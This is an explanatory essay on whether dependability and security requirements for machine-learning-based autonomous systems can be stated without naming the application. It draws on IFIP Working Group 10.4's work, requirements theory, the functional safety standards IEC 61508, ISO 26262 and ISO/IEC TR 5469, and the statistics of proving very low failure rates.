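# Can dependability and security requirements for machine-learning-based autonomous systems be stated without naming the application?

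## The question and the concepts it rests on

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Many such systems now contain machine-learning (ML) components, parts whose behaviour developers obtain by fitting them to data instead of programming them line by line. In transport, a robotaxi uses ML components to find pedestrians and vehicles in its camera images, and drives through traffic with nobody at the wheel. In healthcare, a program checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist looking at them. In manufacturing, a camera-guided robot arm picks parts off a conveyor while people work within its reach.

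Whether people can rely on such machines depends on two properties, dependability and security. Dependability is the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Security is the combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability, maintained against unauthorized access or change. The three systems fail in different ways (a collision, a missed disease, a crushed hand), but they share a technology and many of its weaknesses. A requirement here is a statement of what must hold in the world where the system operates. If one requirement held for all three systems, each industry would not have to write its own, and regulators would have one text to enforce.

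Researchers in dependable computing have doubted that anyone can write these requirements without naming the application. The doubt appears in *Dependability and Security Imperatives for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, a project proposal for the winter 2019 business meeting of Working Group 10.4 of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP). The group has dealt with dependable computing and fault tolerance since 1980.

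### The working group's argument

The group concluded that a statement of dependability imperatives "appears to be necessarily application-dependent", though it had hoped to state imperatives for research and development "without reference to a particular type of system or application domain". Every attribute of dependability depends on a notion of failure. Failure is a transition from correct to incorrect service, so defining it requires first defining correct service, which requires some knowledge of who or what the system serves. For example, a passenger in a robotaxi and a patient in front of a retinal camera want different things from the machine, and incorrect service to one has no counterpart for the other. The group added that the same "likely" holds for security, but gave no separate argument for this.

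The argument rests on two premises that need separate tests. The first is that a service presupposes someone who is served, which is true of any computer system, including a payroll program. The second is about the technology: the group claimed that correct service is "elusive" when a system uses AI.

Acting on its conclusion, the group chose automated road vehicles as its application because they were the most pervasive candidate in the United States, Europe and Asia. This choice allowed it to define failure. The group took a scale of severity from a report by the research organisation RAND: contact between the vehicle and its surroundings, a crash with property damage above a certain cost, and then crashes that cause injury, severe injury and death. The project aimed to identify and justify problems and to recommend what engineers should do, avoid or postpone, but it expressly excluded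 solving those problems.

IFIP Working Group 10.4's white paper *Intelligent Vehicle Dependability and Security* followed. It concentrated on levels 3 to 5 of the engineering society SAE International's scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). It listed five areas of work: measures, standards, the use of machine learning, design methods, and assurance and certification. According to the working group's *WG 10.4 Concludes Multi-Year Project on Intelligent Vehicle Dependability and Security* (2024), the project ended in February 2024 with a presentation of its findings at the group's 85th meeting. The group has put a final report online with the workshop presentations and recordings.

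### Service, fault, error and failure

The argument's vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. They traced their work back to a committee that Working Group 10.4 and a committee of the IEEE Computer Society formed jointly in 1980. They wanted definitions general enough to cover anything from a single logic gate to a network of computers with human operators.

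In their scheme, a system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A user is another system, either a person or a machine, that receives the service. Service is correct when it implements the system's function, which is what people intend the system to do. A failure is the event in which delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

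The developers of a small robot that carries parcels along town pavements might train its person detector on pictures with hardly any wheelchairs. This gap in the data is a fault, and it lies dormant until the robot meets a wheelchair user. The detector then reports an empty path, which is an error in the robot's internal picture of the street. If a second sensor stops the robot in time, nobody outside notices anything and no failure occurs. If the robot rolls into the wheelchair, its service has failed.

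The detector's user is the planning software, and for the planner a false report of an empty path is already a failure of the detector. Avižienis and colleagues described the general pattern, in which a component's failure acts as a fault in the system that contains it. Whether an event counts as a failure therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary and on who or what uses the system.

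Writing about ordinary software in 2004, they also said that a service can fail either because it does not comply with the written specification of its function or because that specification is inadequate. In the second case, the service can meet its specification and still fail, and people may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences. They wrote that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

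Dependability, in the taxonomy, covers five attributes:

- availability: the system is ready to serve correctly when someone needs it;
- reliability: it goes on serving correctly without interruption;
- safety: it does no catastrophic harm to its users or surroundings;
- integrity: it undergoes no improper alteration;
- maintainability: people can repair and modify it.

Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality, the absence of unauthorized disclosure of information. Here, availability covers only authorized actions, and "improper" alteration means unauthorized alteration.

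Dependability and security attributes have the same names for every system, but their importance varies. Availability, integrity and maintainability are generally necessary, in varying degrees, whereas an application may or may not require reliability, safety or confidentiality. Some attributes also conflict. A delivery robot that stops whenever it detects a shadow is very safe but seldom available, so its developers have to decide how much of one attribute to give up for the other.

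### A requirement with blanks

Avižienis and colleagues require a dependability and security specification to state how frequent and how severe service failures may be, for specified classes of fault and a given use environment. Adding the service itself gives a requirement template with four blanks: the service, the acceptable frequency and severity of its failures, the fault classes, and the use environment. Tailoring means filling those blanks, or changing a generic rule, for one application or sector. For the delivery robot, a developer might fill them as follows (the figures are invented).

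| Blank | Entry for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Service | Carry a parcel from the shop to the customer's door, release it to that customer only, and leave other people on the pavement unharmed and unobstructed |
| Use environment | Pavements and signalled crossings of one town; daylight; dry or wet ground, never ice; top speed 1.5 metres per second; pedestrians, dogs, pushchairs and wheelchairs; an operator who can take over by radio |
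| Classes of fault | Worn brakes; dirt on the camera; programming mistakes; gaps in the training data; loss of the radio link; a thief who forges the unlocking message |
| Acceptable frequency and severity | Late parcel: 1 delivery in 50. Pavement blocked for over five minutes: 1 in 2,000. Parcel released to the wrong person: 1 in 100,000. Contact that bruises someone: 1 in 1 million. Serious injury: 1 in 1 billion |

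Almost none of the entries would apply in another industry. A retinal test cannot block a pavement, and a late result might be its least serious failure or, in an emergency clinic, a grave one. The taxonomy allows for this by describing the number of severity levels, their labels, their definitions and the acceptable probability of each as "application-related", so the general framework already includes the working group's point. Separate standards cover how rare the worst failures must be.

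Engineers of automated vehicles use the term operational design domain (ODD) for much of what goes into the environment blank. The ODD is the set of conditions under which designers intend a system to operate, such as places, speeds, weather or, for a medical device, patients. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) gives closed roads, weather conditions and the presence of pedestrians or animals as examples. The taxonomy's use environment is wider than most ODDs because it also includes the people who maintain the system, the infrastructure that supplies it with power or position signals, and intruders.

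A safe state is a condition that the system can enter after a fault and that leaves an acceptable level of risk. For the robot, this usually means standing still at the edge of the pavement. Standing still halfway over a crossing is not safe, so a robot whose camera fails there has to get off the road first. Even a rule as simple as stopping when something breaks therefore has to specify where to stop.

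To convince anyone else, the developer needs a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The robot's safety case would have to link the entries in the table to brake tests, detector tests and records of trial deliveries. The difficult part is linking what the robot's computer does to what happens on the pavement.

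### Why a specification alone is not enough

Requirements engineering has a precise account of that link, which Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out in the 1990s. It separates two things that ordinary speech runs together. A requirement concerns the world. A specification states what the system or component must do at its own interface so that the requirement is met. (In this stricter usage the "dependability and security specification" of the 2004 taxonomy is mostly a requirement.)

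Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, wrote the relation between them as

E, S ⊢ R

where R is the requirement, S the specification, and E a description of the environment, often under the name of domain knowledge. The sign ⊢ means "entail". If a machine that behaves as S describes goes into an environment that has the properties in E, then R will hold there. The University of Waterloo keeps a course glossary, *Terminology*, with definitions from Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". In its terms E is in the indicative mood, since it describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it, while R and S are optative, since they express wishes.

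Jackson insisted that E and S must entail R, which is a stronger relation than "if E and S, then R". Entailment means that R follows from E and S with no additional knowledge of the environment, so an engineer who claims it must have written down every assumption. An implication might be true only because of some further fact about the world that nobody had written down.

The delivery robot shows why E cannot be left out. Leaving machine learning aside for now, suppose the robot has only a range sensor at the front. The requirement is that it stops before touching a person who stands in its path. The specification is that it applies the brakes within 0.2 seconds whenever the sensor reading falls below 2 metres. The specification contains nothing about people, pavements or stopping distance, so the requirement cannot follow from it alone.

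The domain knowledge to add is that the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second at most, a person in the path always produces a correct reading, and the brakes slow the robot by at least 1.5 metres per second in each second. At top speed, the robot covers 0.3 metres in the 0.2 seconds before braking begins. Braking takes at most another 0.75 metres (the square of the speed, 2.25, divided by twice the deceleration, 3). The total is at most 1.05 metres, which is less than 2 metres, so the requirement follows.

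In an early frost, the brakes might slow the robot by only 0.5 metres per second each second. Braking then takes 2.25 metres and the total stopping distance is 2.55 metres, so the robot hits a person 2 metres away. The sensor worked correctly and the software followed its specification, but the requirement failed because one line of E was false. The robot had left its ODD, and S did not cover that case.

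One such accident happened in September 1993, when an airliner landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm and its computer-controlled brakes did not work for nine seconds. It ran off the runway, struck an earth bank and caught fire. *Reliability requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, reports that the inquiry found the braking software had operated according to its specification. According to an account at the University of Bielefeld, the runway was under 3 millimetres of standing water and the aircraft came down with one wing high, so for some time only the right main wheel and the nose wheel touched the ground. The landing logic used contact of both main wheels as one of the signs of a landing, and its designers had not allowed for an aircraft that had landed on only one of them.

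Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, also limit what may appear in a specification. Their example is a turnstile at the entrance of a zoo, where the requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The controlling computer cannot observe an entry. It receives signals when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. The requirement can be turned into a specification only by using two facts about turnstiles, that nobody enters without first pushing the barrier and that nobody can push a locked one. A proper specification refers only to events the machine shares with its environment, constrains only events the machine controls, and bases its conditions on events that have already happened.

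On this account, application knowledge enters twice, in R and again in E. Zave drew the strong conclusion, writing of the 1997 paper that in requirements "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". If that is right, the working group's position was well founded, and the reasons for it were more than twenty years old and did not come from AI.

### What machine learning adds

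The general premise that a service must have someone it serves applies to every computer system, so it cannot explain why ML-based systems should be a special problem. The explanation has to come from S.

Suppose the robot has a camera instead of the range sensor, so that it can tell a person from a lamp post. The designer would like to require it to brake whenever a person is in the path. By the rules of the turnstile example, this is not a specification, because what the computer shares with the street is an array of pixel values, not the event "a person is in the path". A real specification would have to state which of the enormous number of possible arrays show a person, and nobody knows how to write that down. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) treats this as a problem of vocabulary, because formal logic needs defined terms and pixels do not supply any.

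Developers of machine-learning components use labelled examples where ordinary software would have a written specification. For example, they collect images, label the people in them, and let a training procedure find a function that fits the labels. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) concluded that ML models characteristically lack both a requirements specification and a design specification. They proposed treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* instead treats the data used in supervised learning as detailed requirements on the component.

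Data also come from a particular setting. In an illustration by Kuwajima and colleagues, which uses made-up percentages, the specification for a driving system begins with the make-up of the test data: 40 per cent fine days, 30 per cent fine nights, 20 per cent rainy days and 10 per cent rainy nights. Each condition then has its own performance target. On fine days the model should recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians and 80 per cent of vehicles, because pedestrians are numerous then and take priority. On fine nights the target is 85 per cent for both. The definition of what the component must do therefore includes facts about roads, namely the weather and the relative importance of pedestrians.

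In conventional engineering, one could hope to write a specification that leaves out the environment and the customer's requirement. Jackson valued specifications because they let programmers work without mentioning either. A logic gate is the extreme case. Its correct service is a relation between its input and output signals, its user is the next gate, and the manufacturer can state the relation without knowing whether the chip will go into a car or a toaster. The taxonomy's remark that a user may be another system therefore weakens the working group's argument for many components, because they can serve a user without anyone naming an application. The remark helps much less with a pedestrian detector, whose correctness is a relation between its output and the street in front of the camera. An ML component that imitates a known formula would be an exception, since the formula is its specification.

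Interviews with practitioners suggest that industry faces this difficulty too. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, found that people who build perception for driving systems have trouble specifying requirements in advance and often fall back on scenarios and ODDs. They also have trouble detecting when a vehicle has left its ODD, as in the frosty pavement example. The environment may also drift away from the data while the system is in service. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* has a section on such drift, and *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies Jackson and Zave's relation to ML, raises the same concern that requirements fail when assumptions about the domain are incomplete, are violated, or change over time. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues,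 2026) lists dependence on data and the lack of formal guarantees among the open obstacles to verifying and certifying autonomous systems.

So the group's second premise holds, with a qualification. Correct service is no harder to recognize for a delivery robot than for a human courier, since a bystander can tell a delivery from a collision in either case. Engineers lack a written specification of the ML component, but that gap need not be permanent or total. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposes other forms of specification for such components, provided that they have a formally defined meaning and allow automated reasoning.

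### What "domain-independent" can mean

The argument's weak point is its last step. The group showed that requirements have blanks that only an application can fill, but it does not follow that a statement of dependability imperatives must depend on the application, as the group concluded.

A requirement can be written as R(s, e, f, a), where s is the service, e the environment, f the fault classes and a the acceptable failures. The premises establish that no single set of these values is right for the robotaxi, the retinal test and the robot arm. They do not exclude a rule that names no application, such as "for every application, the developer must state s, e, f and a, and show that the system satisfies them". This rule is still an imperative, and a developer who has never written down the conditions of use has broken it. In a more technical example, Kuwajima and colleagues say that developers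 of a safety-critical ML system should record the model structure, the training data and the training settings, including the random number seeds, so that others can reproduce the training. Their illustrations come from driving, but the instruction applies equally to a retinal test.

The meaning of "imperative" also changes in the proposal, from imperatives for research and development at the start to imperatives for dependability at the end. A research task can be general even when a product requirement is not. For example, the group asked in its white paper whether methods exist to detect unpredictable anomalies in the outcomes of ML algorithms and to mitigate their effects. It asked this about vehicles, but the question also has to be answered for the retinal test.

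How far requirements can be domain-independent depends on what "domain-independent" means, and the term has at least three readings. In the weakest, different fields use the same names for the attributes. Engineers of cars and of medical devices can both say "availability" and mean readiness for correct service. The working group relied on the 2004 taxonomy, which achieved this. Shared names prevent misunderstandings between specialists, but they don't impose any requirements.

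A more demanding reading is that the requirements form a shared template, in which every application area must fill in the same blanks with its own entries and support them with evidence. The European Union's SECREDAS project took a similar approach. Its description on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists reference architectures and components for automated vehicles, health and rail together, and then use cases with specific requirements for security, safety and privacy. The working group's argument does not count against this reading. Its weakness is that a careless developer can fill in every blank and still omit something important, such as winter conditions in the description of the use environment.

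The strongest reading is that every application could share the same filled-in requirement, with the same service, environment, faults and limits. The group's argument weighs heavily against this for dependability, at least for systems that act in the physical world. The answer is less settled for security. "Unauthorized" means nothing until someone has decided who may do what, so Avižienis and colleagues treated a security policy as a partial specification of a particular system. That supports the group's "likely". Yet attackers in different industries may use the same methods against the same kinds of software, and some defences could be worth requiring in every application.

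Naming the application does not settle the entries either. When the United States planned to replace its ageing air traffic control system, it first limited complete outages to 3 seconds a year. Avižienis and colleagues cited that limit when they warned against very high requirements that nobody has justified. The new contract of 1994 allowed 5 minutes a year, a hundred times as much, for the same application.

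## How rare must failure be? IEC 61508 and the sector standards derived from it

The last blank in the requirement template is the acceptable frequency and severity of failure. Since the late 1990s, industry has had one method for filling in this blank for any product. The method is set out in IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people and is not written for a particular industry. Committees for chemical plants, railways, machinery, nuclear power and cars have since derived their own standards from it. Their changes show how much of a generic safety standard these industries could keep.

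### A common scale for protective functions

IEC 61508 deals with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly. Its basic unit is the safety function, which puts or keeps equipment in a safe state when a particular hazardous event threatens. In a factory, for example, a laser scanner cuts power to a robot arm when somebody walks within the arm's reach.

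Engineers assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The level limits dangerous failures, which leave people unprotected. A scanner that stops the arm for no reason has also failed, but not dangerously. For a function that acts continuously or more than once a year, the limit is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. For a function that acts less often, the limit is the probability that it fails dangerously when needed.

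| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or frequent use) | Probability of failing when needed (rare use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Engineers choose a level by comparing the risk without protection to the risk they can tolerate. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises too high once in ten years, and an explosion is tolerable once in 5,000 years. The emergency shutdown may then fail at most once in 500 calls, a probability of 2 × 10⁻³, which lies in SIL 2. The standard provides the bands and the method, but the plant's owner or regulator sets the tolerable rate of once in 5,000 years. The scale in IEC 61508 is therefore common to all applications, but the required level must be set for each one.

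### What the sectors changed

EN 50129, the railway signalling standard, uses the same hourly bands for the four levels as IEC 61508, but applies them to a "tolerable hazard rate" instead of a frequency of dangerous failure.

ISO 26262, which appeared in 2011, gave the car industry a new way of choosing a level. Engineers rate each hazardous event on severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). Exposure is the share of driving time in which the situation arises. Controllability is the chance that the driver, or somebody else involved, reacts in time to avoid the harm. At least 99 per cent of people would do so at C1, at least 90 per cent at C2, and fewer than 90 per cent at C3. Together, the three ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or no safety level. The level determines the limit on the rate of hardware failure, which must be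 below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for B and C. ASIL A has no limit.

Controllability builds into the scale the assumption that a car has a driver who can respond to faults. A fault in power steering may be acceptable because most drivers can overpower the motor. A robotaxi has nobody to do this, so its developers must give the worst controllability rating to many events that a driver would make harmless.

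Machine builders use ISO 13849, which has five performance levels, from a (10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour) to e (10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷). They choose a level by rating severity, frequency of exposure and the possibility of avoiding the harm, each on a scale of only two values. *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*, an article on the website of the American automation trade association A3, attributes the difference between the automotive and machinery approaches to where the equipment works. Cars travel among untrained members of the public in unpredictable conditions, while machines usually stand in a defined workspace, where a fence can keep people away from the hazard.

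The schemes can rate the same hazard differently. For example, a driverless tractor might tow trolleys between two halls of a plant at walking pace, and its brakes might fail to respond with a person in its path. (The ratings are invented, but they follow the two standards' rules.) The injury could be irreversible, workers cross the route all day, and a person can usually step aside from such a slow vehicle. Under ISO 13849, these conditions give level d, which allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour.

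Now the plant wants to send the tractor across a public road, so its engineers apply ISO 26262. A heavy vehicle can kill a pedestrian, so severity is S3. People are in front of it for more than a tenth of its operating time, so exposure is E4. If 85 per cent of them would get out of the way, controllability is C3, and the result is ASIL D. The hardware failure rate must now be below 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is at least ten times stricter than before, although the tractor and the danger are the same.

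No table can convert one standard's ratings into another's, because the categories have different boundaries. ISO 13849 has two severity ratings, and the more serious one covers both a lost finger and a death, which ISO 26262 separates. A machine builder can treat "can usually step aside" as one category, while a car engineer has to know whether "usually" means 85, 92 or 99 per cent. Someone who learns only that a brake function reached level d cannot work out which ratings led to that level.

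The hourly figures also measure different things. The car industry's hardware measure includes combinations of two faults that the IEC 61508 measure leaves out, so the same circuit scores worse under ISO 26262. Engineers who have tried to match the levels found that ASIL D corresponds to SIL 3 by diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous hardware faults that the system detects for itself, but to SIL 4 by maximum failure rate. The form of the target can also differ. An airbag, which acts rarely, would have a target probability of failure per call under IEC 61508, whereas ISO 26262 has no category for rarely used functions and treats the airbag like a function in constant use.

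### Why the rates do not cover a learned component

All these hourly limits describe random hardware failures. Chips, relays and sensors wear out at rates that manufacturers can measure, and engineers combine the rates of the parts into a rate for the whole. Design mistakes cause systematic failures, which recur whenever the same circumstances recur and stop only when somebody changes the design. For software mistakes, IEC 61508 mainly prescribes methods of specification, programming, review and testing, with more required at higher levels. The premise is that careful work from a written specification leaves few mistakes.

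An ML component's error is usually systematic in this sense. When the delivery robot's detector overlooks a wheelchair user, its computer is executing the learned function correctly. Such errors can be far more frequent than hardware failures. Suppose the computer fails dangerously 10⁻⁸ times per hour, the detector misses one in 10,000 of the people for whom the robot must brake, and five such people appear every hour. The detector then misses someone 5 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is 50,000 times the hardware failure rate, and a hardware certificate gives no information about these misses.

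Car makers responded with a companion standard, ISO 21448, for harm that a vehicle causes when no component has failed. The European Union's rules for approving automated driving systems, Regulation 2022/1426, also distinguish the two cases, requiring a safety concept that keeps the vehicle free of unreasonable risk under both fault and non-fault conditions. Guidance on the regulation from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre treats the evaluation of hardware failures as long established. For functional insufficiencies, such as an unforeseen scenario or a sensor that performs poorly in certain weather, it offers several approaches and recommends adding qualitative arguments to the numbers.

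The generic standard has been slower to deal with AI. While the second edition of IEC 61508 was under revision, two safety researchers at the German statutory accident insurers' institute wrote that it contained no usable information on AI and that the revision would not add any. KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standards, published their article, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. The committees instead addressed AI in a separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions.

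TR 5469 sorts each use of AI along two scales. The usage level describes how the AI could affect safety:

- Level A is AI inside the safety function during operation, for example a vision network that decides when to stop a robot arm.
- Level B is AI that engineers use only while developing the safety function.
- Level C is AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. A network that steers the arm erratically makes the protective scanner act more often, and so gives it more chances to fail.
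- Level D is AI that cannot affect the safety function because the designers have separated the two sufficiently.

Levels A and B each divide further according to whether the AI can make decisions automatically.

The technology class describes how far engineers can show that the AI is sound. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II cannot meet them fully, but engineers can name the properties it needs and find methods to achieve them. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. A small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might belong in Class I, while a large neural network belongs in Class II or III.

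For Class II, developers work through three stages: acquiring the data, deriving the model from the data and from human knowledge, and producing outputs in operation. At each stage they select the properties the system needs, methods for achieving them and criteria for accepting the result. ISO/IEC describes the properties as "ideally generic and application independent", whereas data and specifications vary with the application. Developers still have to select the relevant properties case by case. The committees thus reached the template reading of "domain-independent", starting from engineering practice.

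The article in KAN, which was based on a draft of the report, objected to both scales. A usage level ignores the risk from the whole system and its application, so a network that can stop a toy train could get the same level as one that can stop an express train. The technology class depends on compliance with functional safety standards, but the report was written because those standards do not address AI. The researchers thought the chapter on the characteristics of AI systems would be a better basis for classification. Their first objection applies to any generic scale, because application risk must be determined separately, here by the usual risk assessment under IEC 61508. Their second is harder to answer, because two engineers could disagree about a network's class and be unable to settle it by examining the network.

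A generic text can also unintentionally depend on a particular design. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) examined the report's description of an AI system, in which an algorithm draws information from a model, much as a conventional program might consult an oracle. He compared this with the NF-15B, a modified fighter aircraft on which NASA tested a neural network that adjusted the controls so that a pilot could fly with damaged control surfaces. The network's output goes to the actuators as commands, and no conventional algorithm queries the model for a prediction. Ladkin concluded that the report, as written, does not apply to such adaptive controllers. He tested only one kind of output, a prediction, which the report gives as an example, so revising the text might meet the objection. The case is still relevant to robots and vehicles in which a network directly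 produces steering or motor commands.

The guidance in TR 5469 is not mandatory, though courts may treat such documents as evidence of good professional practice. ISO and IEC set out to turn the guidance into requirements in the successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

Until engineers agree on how to assess a learned safety function, they can design systems that don't need one. ISO/IEC describe a supervision function that holds an AI-controlled system within safe limits. If the supervisor contains no AI, the ordinary SIL applies to it, and the network it supervises may make mistakes. This works well for the robot arm, because a simple scanner can detect when somebody enters a zone, but less well for a robotaxi at 50 kilometres per hour. A supervisor that braked for every object near the lane would leave the car standing still, and a supervisor that could distinguish a waiting pedestrian from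 one about to cross would need the kind of perception it is supposed to check.

### Aviation's target and the road

The best-known numerical safety target comes from aviation, not IEC 61508. When NASA studied computer-controlled flight in the 1970s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first proposed that the flight control system should be as reliable as the aircraft's wings, meaning that it should never fail. Engineers could not design to that requirement, and in a one-page memo of May 1974 the FAA instead referred to a predicted probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

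Aviation regulators explain the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour with a calculation. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of these. New aircraft should do no worse, so all system failures together may cause at most one such accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators assume that an aircraft has about a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, so each may occur at a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. This matches the lower end of the SIL 4 range, but it depends on one industry's accident record and on a round number of failure conditions.

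Members of Working Group 10.4 argued for a comparable target for road vehicles in a 2020 Communications of the ACM column, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety: Lessons from Aviation*. From US accident figures for 2018 and an assumed average speed of 40 miles per hour, they calculated a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per vehicle hour with human drivers. If machines did all the driving at that rate, about 36,500 people would die each year in the United States, or 100 a day. Even machines a hundred times safer would kill 365 a year. The members contrast this with computer-controlled flight, to which they attribute no deaths in over a quarter of a century, and call "better than the average driver" a particularly weak requirement.

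The argument about public tolerance is persuasive. The death of a woman hit by an experimental Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 drew a reaction that no ordinary road death does. But the column counts only the deaths that machines would cause, not those they would prevent. Cars ten times safer than human drivers would miss an aviation-like target by a wide margin, yet by the column's own figures they would save more than 32,000 lives a year if they replaced all human driving. A strict target for entering the market therefore allows more preventable deaths with every year of delay. The case for such a target is stronger where early deaths might end public support for the technology, a setback the column warns about.

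The figures for aircraft and cars also use different units. Aviation's 10⁻⁹ applies to one failure condition, while the figures for cars cover fatal accidents of every kind. For a whole aircraft, the regulators' calculation gives a design budget of 10⁻⁷ catastrophes per flight hour. If each catastrophe killed 150 people, there would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per flight hour, thirty times the human-driven car's rate per vehicle hour. The risk to one passenger, however, would still be only 10⁻⁷ per hour. (Airliners now do much better than this budget.) "As safe as aviation" therefore has no single meaning for a car until someone chooses whether to measure risk per failure condition, per vehicle or per passenger.

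The limits proposed for cars also need careful comparison. In its white paper, IFIP Working Group 10.4 offered 10⁻⁸ fatal crashes per hour as an illustration. The EU regulation gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation in a footnote. The first figure counts crashes and the second counts deaths, but a fatal crash on American roads kills only slightly more than one person on average. After correcting for this difference, the group's limit is roughly nine times stricter than the EU's. It is also about 45 times stricter than the 2018 rate for human drivers in America. The human rate has since stayed within a factor of two of that figure, so the change is too small to matter here.

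The EU's figure looks five times better than human driving only when compared with driving on American roads. According to the JRC, it derives from aggregated data on current road accidents in the EU, so it reflects present European traffic more than it sets a target for improvement. The JRC points out that these data do not represent a competent and careful driver, whose performance the regulation also tells manufacturers to consider where data exist. The figure is not binding, and a manufacturer may use injuries, collisions or the energy of impacts instead if it can show that safety does not fall below that of similar services in the same environment.

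Rates per hour also depend on speed. The column's figure corresponds to 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. A robotaxi with the same death rate per mile that averaged 15 miles per hour in a city would have a rate of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. It would appear more than twice as safe as the average American car only because it travels fewer miles in an hour.

International rules for automated driving have put less weight on such thresholds. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation on automated driving systems at its session of 22–26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. When the forum considered the drafts that March, the working group's co-chair explained that they relied more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria (session report, GlobalAutoRegs).

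### How many hours would prove it

One reason for this caution is the amount of driving that a very low rate demands as evidence. Suppose fatal events occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than λ, a developer needs so many hours without an event that such luck would have a probability of at most 1 − C if the rate were λ. Solving e^(−λT) = 1 − C for T gives

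T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the necessary number of hours is three divided by the rate.

| Rate per hour | Where the figure comes from | Hours without an event, at 95% confidence | Time for 1,000 vehicles driving day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | US human drivers, 2018 (deaths) | 6 × 10⁶ | 8 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | EU indicative criterion (deaths) | 3 × 10⁷ | 3.4 years |
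| 10⁻⁸ | Working group's illustration (fatal crashes) | 3 × 10⁸ | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Aviation (one catastrophic failure condition) | 3 × 10⁹ | 340 years |

One event during the test raises the required testing from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. The formula also assumes that the test roads resemble the roads where the system will be used and that the system doesn't change. Developers often retrain ML components, and on a strict reading the count of test hours restarts from zero with each new version.

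Existing records are small compared with these numbers. In a talk for IFIP Working Group 10.4 in May 2026, Wilfried Steiner of TTTech discussed the claim that the robotaxi operator Waymo had shown its cars to be safe, and said that 100 million miles were probably not enough. For deaths, this is consistent with the formula. 100 million miles without a death would only show that the rate is below 3 per 100 million miles, and human drivers already achieve 1.25. Injuries and minor collisions are far more common, so a fleet can produce good evidence about them much sooner. Steiner also objected that miles are an insufficient measure, because the number of unusual situations a car has met and its response to them are more informative. He listed quantitative acceptance criteria for systems with AI as work for the group in 2026–30, which implies that engineers do not yet have satisfactory ones.

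Aircraft could be certified without first flying three billion hours because the FAA's memo accepted a prediction "by analysis", and the analysis concerned hardware. In the late 1970s, NASA funded two fault-tolerant computers whose redundant processors detected a faulty unit and reconfigured themselves around it. Engineers injected faults, measured the response and put the results into reliability models. They also proved that parts of the design were correct. If processors fail independently, each can have a modest failure rate and the rate at which all of them fail together will still be tiny. No comparable analysis exists for a neural network, so it is much easier to set aviation's target for road vehicles than to prove that they meet it.

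The JRC guidance describes a similar decomposition for automated driving. Suppose a vehicle may overlook at most one pedestrian in 100 million encounters. Testing this directly would take 300 million encounters without a miss. If a camera system and a lidar system (a laser-based range sensor) each independently overlook one pedestrian in 10,000, both will overlook the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. Each system could then be tested separately with about 30,000 encounters. These smaller tests are not enough if the two systems' misses are correlated. Heavy rain can impair both sensors at once, and two networks whose training data lack wheelchair users may both overlook the same person.

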